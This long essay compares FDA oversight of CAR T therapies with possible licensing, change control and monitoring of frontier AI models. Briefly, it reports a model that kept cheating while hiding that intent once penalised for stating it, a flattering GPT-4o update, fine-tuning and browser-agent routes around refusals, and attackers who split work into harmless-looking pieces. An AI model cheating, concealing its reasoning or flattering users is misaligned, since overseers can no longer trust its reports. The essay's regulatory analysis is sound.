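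For many biological products, the FDA also requires the company to send it samples or test records from each batch before sale, but it exempted Kymriah. Lu explains that samples would use up cells the patient needs, and that a bad dose can harm only one patient. Novartis therefore releases each dose based on its own tests, and the FDA relies on its inspection of the plant. FDA inspectors spent five days at Morris Plains in April 2017 and also visited two sites that make and finish the vector. They found problems at all three sites, and the companies had to correct them to the FDA's satisfaction.

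### Why potency is hard to test

FDA regulations define potency as a product's capacity to produce a given result. For Kymriah, that result is clearing leukaemia from a patient's body, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. Novartis instead mixes a sample of the dose with cells that carry CD19 and measures how much interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, the T cells release.

A dose that releases no interferon-gamma probably has a receptor that does not work. But the amount released varied greatly from one trial dose to the next, and the FDA had difficulty relating it to safety or effectiveness.

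A weak link between potency results and patient outcomes is not surprising. The T cells have to recognise the cancer, kill it, multiply and survive, and the potency test measures only an early sign of recognition. Much also depends on the patient and the cancer. The test can therefore detect a defective product without predicting how well a working one will do. ELIANA was also poorly suited to finding a correlation, because only 11 of the 63 patients failed to go into remission and most doses that failed their release tests never reached a patient.

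### Doses that missed the limits

If the release limits separate good doses from bad ones, patients who get doses outside them should do worse. Commercial production of Kymriah provided an unplanned test. The FDA required at least 80% of the cells in a dose to be alive. Novartis had aimed for 70% in its trials, and its commercial doses often fell short of 80%. It could not sell the doses that failed. Doctors could still obtain them, with the FDA's agreement, through an expanded access programme or by applying to treat a single patient with an experimental product, BioPharma Dive reported in late 2018. Novartis supplied these doses free. Kymriah's price for leukaemia was then $475,000.

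A year later BioPharma Dive described the early results. In one analysis, 29 of 102 lymphoma patients received doses in which less than 80% of the cells were alive, and they responded about as often as the others. In another, 14 of 92 leukaemia patients received such doses, and all 14 went into complete remission.

*Out-of-specification tisagenlecleucel does not compromise safety or efficacy* (Rossoff, Baggott and colleagues, 2021) followed 185 children and young adults with leukaemia at 15 American hospitals. Twenty-four of them received a dose through the special route because either the product or the blood cells used to make it did not meet a specification.

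| | Outside the limits (24 patients) | Within the limits (161 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete remission at day 28 | 83% | 85% |
| Alive after a year | 85% | 70% |
| No relapse or other failure after a year | 55% | 51% |
| Severe cytokine release syndrome | 17% | 19% |
| Neurological side effects | 8% | 22% |
| Infections | 54% | 37% |

None of the differences in side effects was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of effectiveness, since 20 remissions among 24 patients are compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 95%. The doses had also missed their limits narrowly. Seventeen of the 24 had too low a percentage of living cells, but all 17 would have met the 70% threshold from the trials. Only two had failed the interferon-gamma test. Every dose still contained enough living cells with the receptor, so Rossoff and colleagues could not examine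 what happens when a patient gets too few.

The study is therefore good evidence that the 80% limit was stricter than necessary, but weak evidence about the other limits. *A distinct CAR-T cell phenotype mediates therapeutic response at limited doses* notes that higher doses are generally associated with better outcomes, although some patients respond to low doses. *Peripheral Blood CD4/CD8 Ratio Predicts Out‐of‐Specification Products in Lisocabtagene Maraleucel Manufacturing*, a paper on Breyanzi, warns that doses with fewer living cells or an altered mix of T cells may work less well and be more toxic.

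Doses fail often enough that it matters where the limits are set. *Impact of cellular composition and T‐cell senescence of mononuclear cell concentrates* describes 56 cell collections sent to Novartis. Thirty-four yielded a dose within the limits, 10 yielded a dose outside them, and Novartis abandoned the other 12. The failure rate was 39%, compared with 9% in the trial that supported approval.

A regulator that sets a limit with little evidence will sometimes set it wrongly, and an AI regulator would have to set most of its limits with little evidence. The special route let these patients be treated despite an overly strict limit, and it produced the evidence for changing that limit.

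### The plant that nobody could visit

The FDA delayed approving Breyanzi rather than license a product whose vector plant it had not inspected. Bristol Myers Squibb (2020) announced in May that the FDA had moved its deadline back three months, to 16 November, after the company sent more information at the agency's request. In October, FDA inspectors spent seven days at the plant in Bothell, Washington, that would make the doses. But the vector came from a plant in Texas, which pandemic travel restrictions kept the inspectors from visiting, according to the Journal for Clinical Studies. Bristol Myers Squibb disclosed that November that the FDA had put off its decision.

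The FDA approved Breyanzi on 5 February 2021, 81 days after the revised deadline (Bristol Myers Squibb, 2021). The licence names the Bothell plant as the manufacturing site. Patients with a fast-growing lymphoma had to wait because inspectors could not travel. An AI regulator with too few inspectors could cause a similar delay, and 81 days is a large part of the time a frontier model remains its developer's best.

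### Comparability after a change

Manufacturers keep changing their processes. When they do, they need evidence of comparability, which means that the new product need not be identical to the old one but must be similar enough for the old clinical data still to apply.

Two versions of a cell therapy can pass the same release tests and still not count as the same product. Kymriah began as a therapy made at the University of Pennsylvania, and Novartis redesigned both the vector and the process. In a side-by-side study, cells from Penn and Novartis all met every release limit, but they differed significantly in how they grew and how readily they took up the gene. Lu records that the FDA did not consider the two products comparable. The FDA counted side effects but not remissions in the five ELIANA patients who received German-made cells, so it was more willing to apply evidence of harm from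 one product to another than evidence of benefit.

The cleanest way to compare two processes is to divide one donor's cells, run half through each, and repeat this with other donors. Suppose the company and the FDA agree that a difference of up to d in the share of cells with the receptor is harmless, and let s be the standard deviation of the differences between paired halves. If the processes are really equivalent, the number of donors needed for an 80% chance of proving it, with a 5% risk of error, is roughly

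n ≈ 8.6 × (s/d)².

With d at 10 percentage points, and after a correction for small samples, the study needs about 11 donors if s is 10 points and 36 if s is 20. Each donor requires two manufacturing runs, so the larger study needs 72 runs.

Friends of Cancer Research's *Regulatory and Operational Considerations for Cell-Based Therapies* (2026), written with a working group that included several CAR T manufacturers, says that proving comparability can cost more than a manufacturing improvement is worth, so companies postpone changes or save them up to make together. If the old plant has closed, a paired comparison may be impossible.

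FDA rules reduce the burden by sorting changes by risk. A company needs advance approval for a change with substantial potential to harm the product. It notifies the agency of a moderate change and can usually go ahead after 30 days, and it lists minor changes in an annual report. In December 2025 the FDA used one letter to approve a new use for Breyanzi and an updated specification for one of its components. The request was number 644 in that licence's file, which gives some idea of how much paperwork a cell therapy involves.

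Evidence can also carry over between products with different names. Kite's Tecartus has the same receptor as Yescarta and is made with the same vector. The main difference is an extra step that separates the T cells from the cancerous B cells often found in the blood of patients with mantle cell lymphoma or leukaemia. Kite could therefore use Yescarta's data on the receptor and the vector, but it still had to run a trial of Tecartus because that data couldn't show how patients with another cancer would respond. Friends of Cancer Research wants the FDA to let companies use data from related products more widely, including when they set release limits.

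In 2026 the FDA loosened some of its manufacturing expectations, or at least described them more generously. FDA's *Flexible Requirements for Cell and Gene Therapies to Advance Innovation* (2026) says that companies need not make three batches to validate a process, that minor changes during development should not require onerous comparability data, and that the agency will consider revising release limits after approval. According to Covington's *FDA Announces a Flexible Approach on Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Control* (2026), this mostly restated existing practice. AABB's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on CMC Flexibility for Cell and Gene Therapy* (2026) reports that final guidance followed in May, aimed particularly at serious conditions without good treatments.

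Craven (2026) reports in *FDA finalizes guidance on CMC flexibilities for cell and gene therapies* that, under the guidance, a company may be able to sell validation batches before it finishes the validation study. Craven also quotes a manufacturing executive at Allogene whose team worried about a batch that came close to a limit, then found that it reflected normal variation. At the same meeting, Kimberly Schultz of the FDA said that the agency recommends very wide limits during development. If a batch falls outside them, the company has reason to consult the FDA and may still be able to use the batch. This approach might have corrected a limit like Kymriah's 80% rule sooner.

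### What would an AI licence cover?

Copies of an AI model do not vary the way CAR T doses do. A developer can compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model's entire parameter file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. An inspector could use the hash to confirm in minutes that the model on a company's servers is the one that testers examined, a far more exact check than any identity test for CAR T cells.

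But people use a whole system, which includes the parameters, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), tools such as a web browser, and safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. A developer can change the other parts without changing the parameters or their hash. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for several hours, and its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the instructions given to the model, not the model itself.

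Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation governs the molecule even more than the firm, and that AI has no equally clear unit to regulate. But the FDA had no single molecule to license in CAR T therapy either, and it relied on a process and a set of limits instead.

A regulator could apply the same solution to AI by licensing one set of parameters together with the conditions under which testers examined it: which tools it may use, which safeguards must be running, and what the system prompt may not override. Licensing only the parameters would miss changes like Grok's, and licensing every detail of the system would require amendments several times a day. A business customer could build whatever it liked within the tested conditions, but somebody would need to test the model again for use outside them.

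Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, makes it harder to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI suggest treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. That threshold is a sensible way to identify big changes in capability, but it works badly for safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could accidentally weaken refusals. An AI regulator would do better to follow the FDA and classify changes by what they might affect rather than by their size.

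### What an inspector could check

FDA inspectors examine the manufacturing plant because release tests don't catch every defect. An AI inspector would have similar reasons to examine how a developer made its model.

Training data would show whether the model had been trained on the test questions, which can make a good score meaningless. It would also show whether the developer had removed material on dangerous subjects, as it claimed.

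Records of the training stages matter because some methods can make later tests less reliable. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing it down. An inspector who knew about the penalty would know not to trust that model's reasoning, even if it showed no sign of cheating.

For AI models, security is the counterpart of chain of identity in CAR T manufacturing. The inspector would check who can copy or alter the model's parameters, and whether the version in use matches the one in the records. The inspector could also use evaluation records to see whether the developer had reported only its best results.

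Good records in all four areas would still not predict how the model behaves. Process control works for CAR T therapy largely because the process is repeated. Novartis had made dozens of doses by the time it applied for a licence, so the FDA could see how much the results varied when the process stayed the same. A developer trains each frontier model once at full scale and usually changes the recipe for the next. It can repeat smaller runs or the cheaper later stages of training, but neither shows how much a second full run would differ from the first. OpenAI's established process had also produced acceptable updates before it produced the overly flattering GPT-4o update.

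An AI process inspection would therefore resemble the sterility test more than the potency test. It could reveal known faults and unreliable evidence, which would be valuable, but a regulator would still have to test the finished system to judge its behaviour.

### Worked example: new refusals and a new tool

Suppose a developer has a licence for a chatbot that turns away too many legitimate questions about medicines and chemicals. It retrains the model on a few thousand examples to make it refuse less often. In the same update, it adds a tool that lets the model run programs on a computer connected to the internet. The regulator has to decide which of the old test results still apply, using these criteria:

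- A result stands if the update cannot plausibly affect what the test measured.
- If an effect is possible but unlikely, the developer tests a sample on the old and new versions. The result stands if the difference is within a margin that the regulator set beforehand.
- If the update was meant to change the behaviour in question, or gives the model a new way to act, the developer repeats the test in full.

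| Earlier result | Effect of retraining | Effect of the tool | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the stored parameters | None, if storage is unchanged | None, if the tool runs on a separate computer | Stands |
| Accuracy of medical answers without tools | Possible but unlikely | None | Check a sample |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | Intended | The model can now act as well as answer | Repeat |
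| Resistance to prompts designed to defeat refusals | Likely | More ways to attack | Repeat |
| Ability to carry out a cyberattack | Unlikely | Likely | Repeat with the tool |
| Response to malicious instructions hidden on web pages | No earlier result | New risk | Add a test |

The sample check requires about 4,900 questions for each version if the licensed version makes a serious error in 1% of medical answers and the regulator will tolerate an increase of half a percentage point. This assumes that the versions are equally good and uses the same 5% and 80% figures as before. A computer can run the questions in an afternoon, though checking the answers takes longer. To avoid biocreep, the developer should always compare the update with the version that the regulator originally licensed.

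The developer has to repeat the refusal tests on the retrained model with the tool attached, because testing in conversation alone would miss the tool's effect. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that models that refused harmful requests as chatbots often complied when they controlled a web browser.

By these criteria the old licence doesn't cover the update, and the developer may not release it until the regulator has seen the new results. The developer can still use two of the five earlier results. If it had released the retraining without the tool, it would have had to repeat only the two tests of refusals.

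### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that had to approve every such update separately would soon have a long queue. The FDA can already avoid this for medical devices that use AI. In December 2022, in the same act that reformed accelerated approval, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and meets its targets. For instance, a company might get permission to retrain tumour-detection software on images from new scanners, as long as the share of tumours the software detects stays above a stated figure.

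CAR T manufacturers would like something similar. Friends of Cancer Research has proposed a version for cell therapies, in which a company and the FDA would agree in advance on how release limits and tests should change as experience accumulates.

The retraining in the example would suit this kind of plan. The developer could state that it may adjust refusals, name the tests it will repeat, and accept a limit on how often the model complies with dangerous requests. The new tool is harder to approve beforehand. A plan could cover a calculator or a search of the developer's own help pages, but the risks of a tool that can act on other people's computers depend on what it does, and nobody can test that until the tool exists.

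The FDA also expects a device updated under a plan to keep its intended use, which helps the agency tell when an update to a tumour detector goes too far. Because a general-purpose model has no specific intended use, its plan would have to set the limit another way, perhaps by listing the kinds of action the model may take without a person's approval. The developer would also judge its own updates against the plan, much as Novartis judges its own doses of Kymriah. The FDA can tolerate this from Novartis partly because one bad dose reaches one patient, whereas a bad update to a popular model can reach millions of people on the same day. An AI regulator would therefore have reason to see the test results before each release, even for changes it had approved in advance.

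## Restricted use and long-term monitoring after approval

A licence can limit who may use a product and require the company to monitor the product's effects. These limits prevent only the harms that the regulator already expects. Monitoring cannot protect the first people harmed, but it can reveal unexpected harms and show when a limit's burden outweighs its benefit.

The FDA restricted CAR T therapies to certified hospitals because they can cause two dangerous reactions, which usually begin within days of the infusion. It also ordered 15-year studies because the inserted gene might cause cancer, a risk that hospitals could not prevent. The FDA has since dropped the certification requirement, but it still requires the studies.

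### The hospital rule

One of the two reactions is cytokine release syndrome, the inflammation that the multiplying cells set off. The other is neurological toxicity, in which patients become confused, lose words or have seizures, and in rare cases die from brain swelling. Staff who recognise either reaction early can usually control it with steroids or, for cytokine release syndrome, tocilizumab. Tocilizumab blocks the receptor for interleukin-6, one of the signalling proteins that drive the inflammation. It was already an arthritis drug when the FDA extended its approval to cytokine release syndrome at the same time as licensing Kymriah, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA approves Novartis’ CAR-T therapy for leukemia*.

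To be certified under the REMS, a hospital had to show that it could manage these reactions by training its staff and keeping at least two doses of tocilizumab on site for each patient, ready to give within two hours. Novartis could not ship Kymriah to an uncertified hospital. This rule was easy to enforce because the company made each dose for a named patient and knew where it was going.

The restriction probably sped up Kymriah's approval, and Citeline credited the early approval partly to the REMS. A trial with 68 treated patients could not show how ordinary hospitals would manage the reactions, but the FDA had less need to know this if only prepared hospitals gave the therapy. The rule also added little burden at first. Pharmaceutical Commerce did not expect it to hold back sales, since the therapy was already so complex to administer.

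### Why the FDA removed it

On 26 June 2025 the FDA ended the REMS for the six products that had one. Aucatzyl, licensed seven months earlier, never had one. The FDA (2025) explained that specialists now had guidelines and long experience with both reactions, and that reports of them had remained stable. It also wanted to spare hospitals the work of complying and help patients in rural areas get treatment.

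The agency relaxed other precautions in the same decision. Patients previously had to stay near the treatment centre for four weeks and avoid driving for eight. Both periods are now two weeks, as Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*.

Doctors had lobbied for the change. ASTCT's *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025) describes a workshop the society held in June 2023 for more than 70 clinicians, regulators, accreditors and manufacturers. The participants concluded that other institutions already did the work of the REMS. Accrediting bodies audit the hospitals, professional societies write the treatment guidelines, and a national registry collects the outcomes. The society represents transplant and cell therapy specialists, who had an interest in this conclusion because they bore the paperwork,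 but the institutions they cited would remain after the REMS ended.

The stable reports are weaker evidence because they came in while hospitals were following the REMS, so they provide little information about what happens without it. The FDA could have learned more by removing the REMS from some hospitals a year before the rest and comparing the two groups. It removed the REMS everywhere at once, so any effect can be detected only as a change over time.

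The labels still carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about both reactions. Companies must still report adverse events and carry out the 15-year studies. The FDA can also relax limits on which patients should get a product. In November 2026, it removed a statement from the label of Breyanzi (liso-cel) that had excluded patients with lymphoma that starts in the central nervous system, according to *FDA Removes Limitations of Use for Liso-Cel* (Ryan, 2026).

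### Staged access to AI models

AI developers have voluntarily restricted some of their models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but could not tell how much it helped find them in practice.

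In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic now offers one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

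OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals who verify their identity. It also tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards. It withheld the largest version at first and published progressively larger versions over nine months.

| | CAR T hospital rule | Staged access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | The FDA | The developer |
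| Who qualified | Hospitals that could treat the reactions | Organisations the developer trusts |
| Whom it mainly protected | The patient | People other than the user |
| How it worked | The company shipped only to certified hospitals | The developer controls accounts and filters requests |
| Who can lift it | The FDA | The developer |

A hospital that wants to treat leukaemia has no reason to misuse Kymriah, so the FDA only had to check its competence. An AI developer also has to judge an applicant's intentions, because a competent applicant with bad intentions is the most dangerous kind. It has to trust each of the applicant's employees who can log in, and a stolen password could give access to someone it never approved.

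Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the split between them depends heavily on the safeguards. Someone who gets round Fable's safeguards may gain much of what Anthropic reserves for approved organisations. Novartis, by contrast, kept patients' CAR T doses in its own freezer, so an uncertified hospital could not have obtained one through a similar workaround.

### When to lift a limit

The FDA lifted the hospital rule once doctors could reliably treat the harm. For a model that is good at hacking, the equivalent condition is that software owners can fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. To measure this, the organisations with early access could report each serious flaw they find and the date it was fixed. A regulator could then tie wider release to the share of important systems that have installed the fixes. A fixed delay would be simpler, but it would end even if the flaws hadn't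 been fixed.

Good behaviour by the approved organisations should be treated as weak evidence of how the public would use the model, because the developer chose organisations it trusted. CAR T therapies had less of this problem, since a patient's cells react in much the same way wherever the infusion takes place.

Tests of the safeguards are more informative. A developer could pay skilled attackers, chosen by outsiders, to try to get restricted help from the public version. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt is probably below about 1%. Persistent attackers can succeed even when the average rate is low, so a better requirement would be based on the time and skill needed to find a method that works repeatedly.

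A limit can also stop being useful while the model is still dangerous. Once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, perhaps six months later, restricting the original mostly inconveniences honest users. A regulator that lifts the limit for this reason should say so, because users may otherwise conclude that it found the model safe.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The release turned out well enough, but the same reasoning would be risky for a more dangerous model, because seeing no misuse is good evidence only if someone could have detected it.

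### Following patients for 15 years

The FDA suspected from the beginning that CAR T cells might cause cancer. *Peripheral T cell lymphoma following CD19-targeted chimeric antigen receptor T cell therapy* describes how earlier gene therapy for an inherited immune disorder caused T-cell cancers when the inserted gene disturbed a patient's own genes. When the FDA reviewed Kymriah for lymphoma in 2018, its staff again recommended a 15-year study.

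In these observational studies, researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. The companies rely mainly on patient registries run by the Center for International Blood and Marrow Transplant Research and its European counterpart. Hospitals enter each consenting patient's disease and treatment, then report on survival, relapse and new cancers at set intervals. Because the registries include patients who had no bad outcomes, researchers can calculate how often bad outcomes occur. Nobody treated under the 2017 licence will complete 15 years of follow-up before August 2032.

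Adverse event reporting is faster and less orderly. A doctor or patient who suspects that a product caused harm can tell the company or the FDA. Under federal rules, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must report it within 15 days, even if nobody has established that the product caused it. The FDA puts the reports in a database and looks for patterns. This system relies on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

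### How the secondary cancers came to light

Six years after the first licence, reports of T-cell cancers in treated patients had accumulated. The FDA listed them as a possible sign of serious risk in its quarterly report for July to September 2023. On 28 November the FDA (2023) announced an investigation covering all six products then on the market. It advised doctors to monitor patients for new cancers for the rest of their lives, and to ask the manufacturer how to collect samples for testing.

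By the end of December the FDA knew of 22 cases of secondary T cell cancer, after more than 27,000 doses of CAR T therapy. AABB's *CBER Leaders Address Secondary Cancers After CAR T-Cell Therapy in NEJM Editorial* (2024) attributes these figures to an article by two senior officials, Peter Marks and Nicole Verdun. ESMO's *Development of secondary T cell cancers* reports that in the 14 cases with enough information to establish timing, the cancer appeared between 1 and 19 months after the infusion. Laboratories had sequenced the cancer in three cases and found the receptor gene in all of them.

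The FDA began changing CAR T labels in January 2024 and in April required a boxed warning about T cell cancers (FDA, 2024). It had concluded that these cancers could appear within weeks of the infusion and could be fatal. *Toxicities of CAR-T, Bispecific Antibodies, and Antibody–Drug Conjugates in Multiple Myeloma* cites an analysis of 17 reported cases, about 41% of them fatal.

The European Medicines Agency, the FDA's counterpart in the European Union, made a more thorough count. *Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy* (Berg, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes 38 cases among about 42,500 patients worldwide by 11 April 2024, or roughly nine in 10,000. That is several times the estimate Frederick Locke, a leading specialist at the Moffitt Cancer Center, gave when the FDA announced its investigation. He said that one or two patients in 10,000 might develop T-cell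 lymphoma (Moffitt Cancer Center, *FDA Investigating ‘Serious Risk’ of Malignancy After CAR T Therapy*).

A T-cell cancer after treatment is not necessarily a cancer caused by treatment. People with B-cell cancers already have a higher risk of T-cell cancers than the general population. Berg and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 extra cases per 100,000 patients per year from before CAR T therapy. If the 42,500 patients had been under observation for two years each on average, that alone would produce about

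42,500 × 2 × 18/100,000 ≈ 15 cases.

The count could not show whether the therapy had caused the cancers, so investigators looked for the receptor gene, which enters a patient's cells only through the therapy. If most of the cancer cells carry it, the cancer very probably grew from a CAR T cell. Laboratories had tested 19 of the 38 cancers. Seven consisted of cells with the gene, seven had no trace of it, and five contained only a little, probably from CAR T cells that had moved into the tumour. The European agency judged the therapy a probable cause in the first seven cases and a possible cause in 13 untested cases.

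Even after a biopsy, doctors can be unsure whether a growth is a T-cell lymphoma. *A clonally expanded nodal T-cell population diagnosed as T-cell lymphoma* describes 626 patients treated at one American cancer centre. Three had possible T-cell lymphomas, and only one of these growths clearly carried the receptor gene. Another disappeared by itself after the biopsy.

The FDA left the CAR T products on the market because their benefits still outweighed the risk. Nearly all the patients had a cancer that had returned or resisted other treatment, and that cancer was far more likely to kill them than a new one was. Other treatments can also cause cancer, and AACR's *Risk of Secondary Cancers After CAR T Therapy* describes a study in which patients who received CAR T therapy were no more likely to develop a second cancer of any kind than patients who received other standard treatments. The balance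 of benefit and risk would be less favorable for an autoimmune disease that patients can live with for decades.

### Why the trials could not have found them

If each patient has probability p of developing the cancer, the chance that a trial of n patients includes no case is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The FDA's count gives p = 22/27,000, or about one in 1,230. For the 63 patients in ELIANA's main analysis, the chance of seeing no case is (1 − 22/27,000)⁶³ ≈ 95%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a trial needs enough patients to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 5%:

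n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 22/27,000) ≈ 3,700.

| Patients | What the number represents | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | ELIANA's main analysis | 5% |
| 750 | Main trials of the first six products combined, roughly | 46% |
| 1,000 | Minimum size of Kymriah's 15-year study | 56% |
| 1,500 | Minimum size of Yescarta's 15-year study | 71% |
| 3,700 | | 95% |

Relapsed childhood leukaemia is far too rare for a trial of 3,700 patients. If no T-cell cancers occur in a trial of 63 patients, the result can rule out only a risk above about 4.6%, which is more than 50 times the rate later observed.

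The 15-year studies are also small for detecting rare cancers. At the reported rate, Kymriah's study of 1,000 patients would have had only slightly better than an even chance of including a single case. Longer follow-up should raise the number, because more cancers will have had time to appear. But a single case would hardly have persuaded anyone that the therapy caused it. The FDA found the problem by pooling reports about six similar products from every hospital that used them.

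Small studies can also give very different estimates. Berg and colleagues list one study with one case among 449 patients, another with three among 11,345, and a third with none among 355. These studies don't necessarily disagree, because one case among 449 patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 18,000 and one in 80.

### What reported cases leave out

The 22 cases were a lower bound on T-cell cancers in treated patients. The count included a cancer only if it developed before the end of 2023, a doctor diagnosed it correctly and connected it with an infusion that might have taken place years earlier at another hospital, and someone reported it. Many of the treated patients had received their cells only recently, so most of their risk may still have been ahead of them.

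MDedge's *CAR T cell do benefits still outweigh risks* reports that FDA officials warned the true number could be higher. If doctors had reported only half the cases, the rate would have been about one in 610. The European agency knew of 25 cases at the end of 2023 and 38 by April 2024. Several thousand more patients had been treated by then, but Berg and colleagues think the FDA's announcement may also have prompted doctors to report cases.

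The number of patients who have received CAR T therapy is known unusually well, because each patient normally gets one dose and the manufacturer knows who received it. For most drugs, regulators can only estimate how many people took them and for how long. Almost all the uncertainty in the CAR T figures is about how many cancers occurred and what caused them. The therapy could have caused fewer than 22 cancers, since some of the 22 cases would have occurred without it.

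Testing could resolve many of these doubts, but laboratories had tested only half of the European agency's cases. The result rarely changes a patient's treatment, so hospitals usually have no clinical reason to order the test, and they need consent to use the sample for research. The agency now requires manufacturers to have a procedure for collecting and testing samples. A regulator will lose some evidence if it waits until harm appears before arranging to keep it.

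### How often companies finish the studies

A monitoring duty is only useful if the company carries it out. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, examined the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 and found that, five years after approval, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 obligations to run further studies (31%).

The figure has not improved much. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* covers 316 requirements that the agency set in the year to September 2018.

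| Status in September 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 | 35% |
| Behind the original schedule | 75 | 24% |
| Released from the duty by the FDA | 64 | 20% |
| Under way, or not yet due to start | 46 | 15% |
| Final report awaiting the FDA's decision | 19 | 6% |

A low completion rate can reflect the length of the studies rather than neglect by companies, since a 15-year safety study remains unfulfilled for 15 years even if it stays on schedule. Of the requirements open in September 2024, 70% were on schedule, as were 83% of those for biological products. But companies failed to send 13% of the annual progress reports due that year, and 18% of those for biological products.

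Other counts are higher or lower because they cover different studies. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes an analysis in which companies had completed 76 of 88 trials, or 86%. The analysis covered only 59 drugs, so this figure is not comparable with the FDA's. The companies were less likely to publish the results of safety trials than of effectiveness trials. Companies complete studies in children much less often. According to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, they completed only 24% by the original deadline and about 60% within ten years of the drug's approval.

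Most old study obligations are eventually resolved, but this can take many years. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* follows 1,636 studies that were open in September 2007, when Congress strengthened the agency's power to order safety studies. By the end of 2024, seventeen years later, the FDA had closed 98% of them. It had closed about a quarter of those at its drug centre by releasing the company from the duty, for example because the study was no longer feasible or useful.

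An AI regulator could set much shorter deadlines and accept fewer excuses, since a developer does not have to recruit patients.

### Watching an AI model in use

AI developers can observe their products more closely than any drug company can. When people use a model on the developer's own computers, the developer can record every request and response, run automated filters that flag signs of misuse, and close an account within minutes. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that Anthropic discovered from its own records, without needing a victim to report it. In September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity and found that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into harmless-looking pieces and pretended to be security testers.

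But looking for rare misuse among many ordinary conversations produces many false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. A filter that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones. Reviewers would have to read more than 1,100 flagged conversations for each real case they find. Developers can reduce the load with a second, more careful filter or by looking for patterns across an account, but each step may also discard some real cases.

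A hospital that gives CAR T therapy knows which product the patient received and usually learns how the patient fared. An AI developer sees a user's request but not its consequences. If the model writes a persuasive email, the developer doesn't know whether the recipient lost money, and the recipient doesn't know that a model wrote it. Some business customers' contracts prevent the developer from keeping their conversations. Nobody can observe all the uses of an open-weight model, because people run it on their own machines.

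This changes the arithmetic of rare harm. If a harm occurs in a share p of uses, and there is a probability d that someone recognises each case and connects it with the model, the number of uses needed for a 95% chance of one recognised case is approximately

n ≈ 3/(p × d).

If a harm occurs once in ten million conversations and the developer recognises every case, 30 million conversations are enough to make it very likely that the developer will find at least one. A popular service could have that many in a morning. If the developer recognises only one case in a thousand, it needs 30 billion. A large number of users makes up for poor detection when each case does little harm. It helps much less when a single case could be catastrophic, because the developer cannot wait for a thousand catastrophes to recognise one.

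Frontier AI has no marker as convenient as the receptor gene for identifying the cause of a harm. Developers can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's output that a computer can detect, but rewriting the text can remove it. Logs are better evidence for agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. If an agent deletes a company's files, investigators can use a complete record of its actions to establish what it did, although they may not learn why. A licence could require developers and business customers to keep such records for a fixed period, much as the European agency now requires manufacturers to arrange for tumour samples.

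AI also has no equivalent of the transplant registry. The public AI Incident Database gathers cases mostly from news reports, so it over-represents incidents that journalists find interesting, and it doesn't record how much AI systems are used. Developers have detailed usage figures but know about few of the outcomes. Dividing the database's incident count by developers' usage figures would produce a meaningless rate, because many incidents never reach the news and many articles don't identify the model.

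A registry could begin with a narrower group, such as hospitals that use a model to help with diagnosis, or companies that let an agent change their live computer systems. Each participant would record the model's version and permissions, then report outcomes at fixed intervals, even when nothing had gone wrong. Participants that use older software or no AI could serve as a comparison. The registry would capture mistakes that organisations can see in their own work, but it would miss misuse by criminals, who would not enrol.

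### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers report serious incidents or submit to outside checks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that it inspired the other two.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find from internal use of their models. The public can report incidents too, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers.

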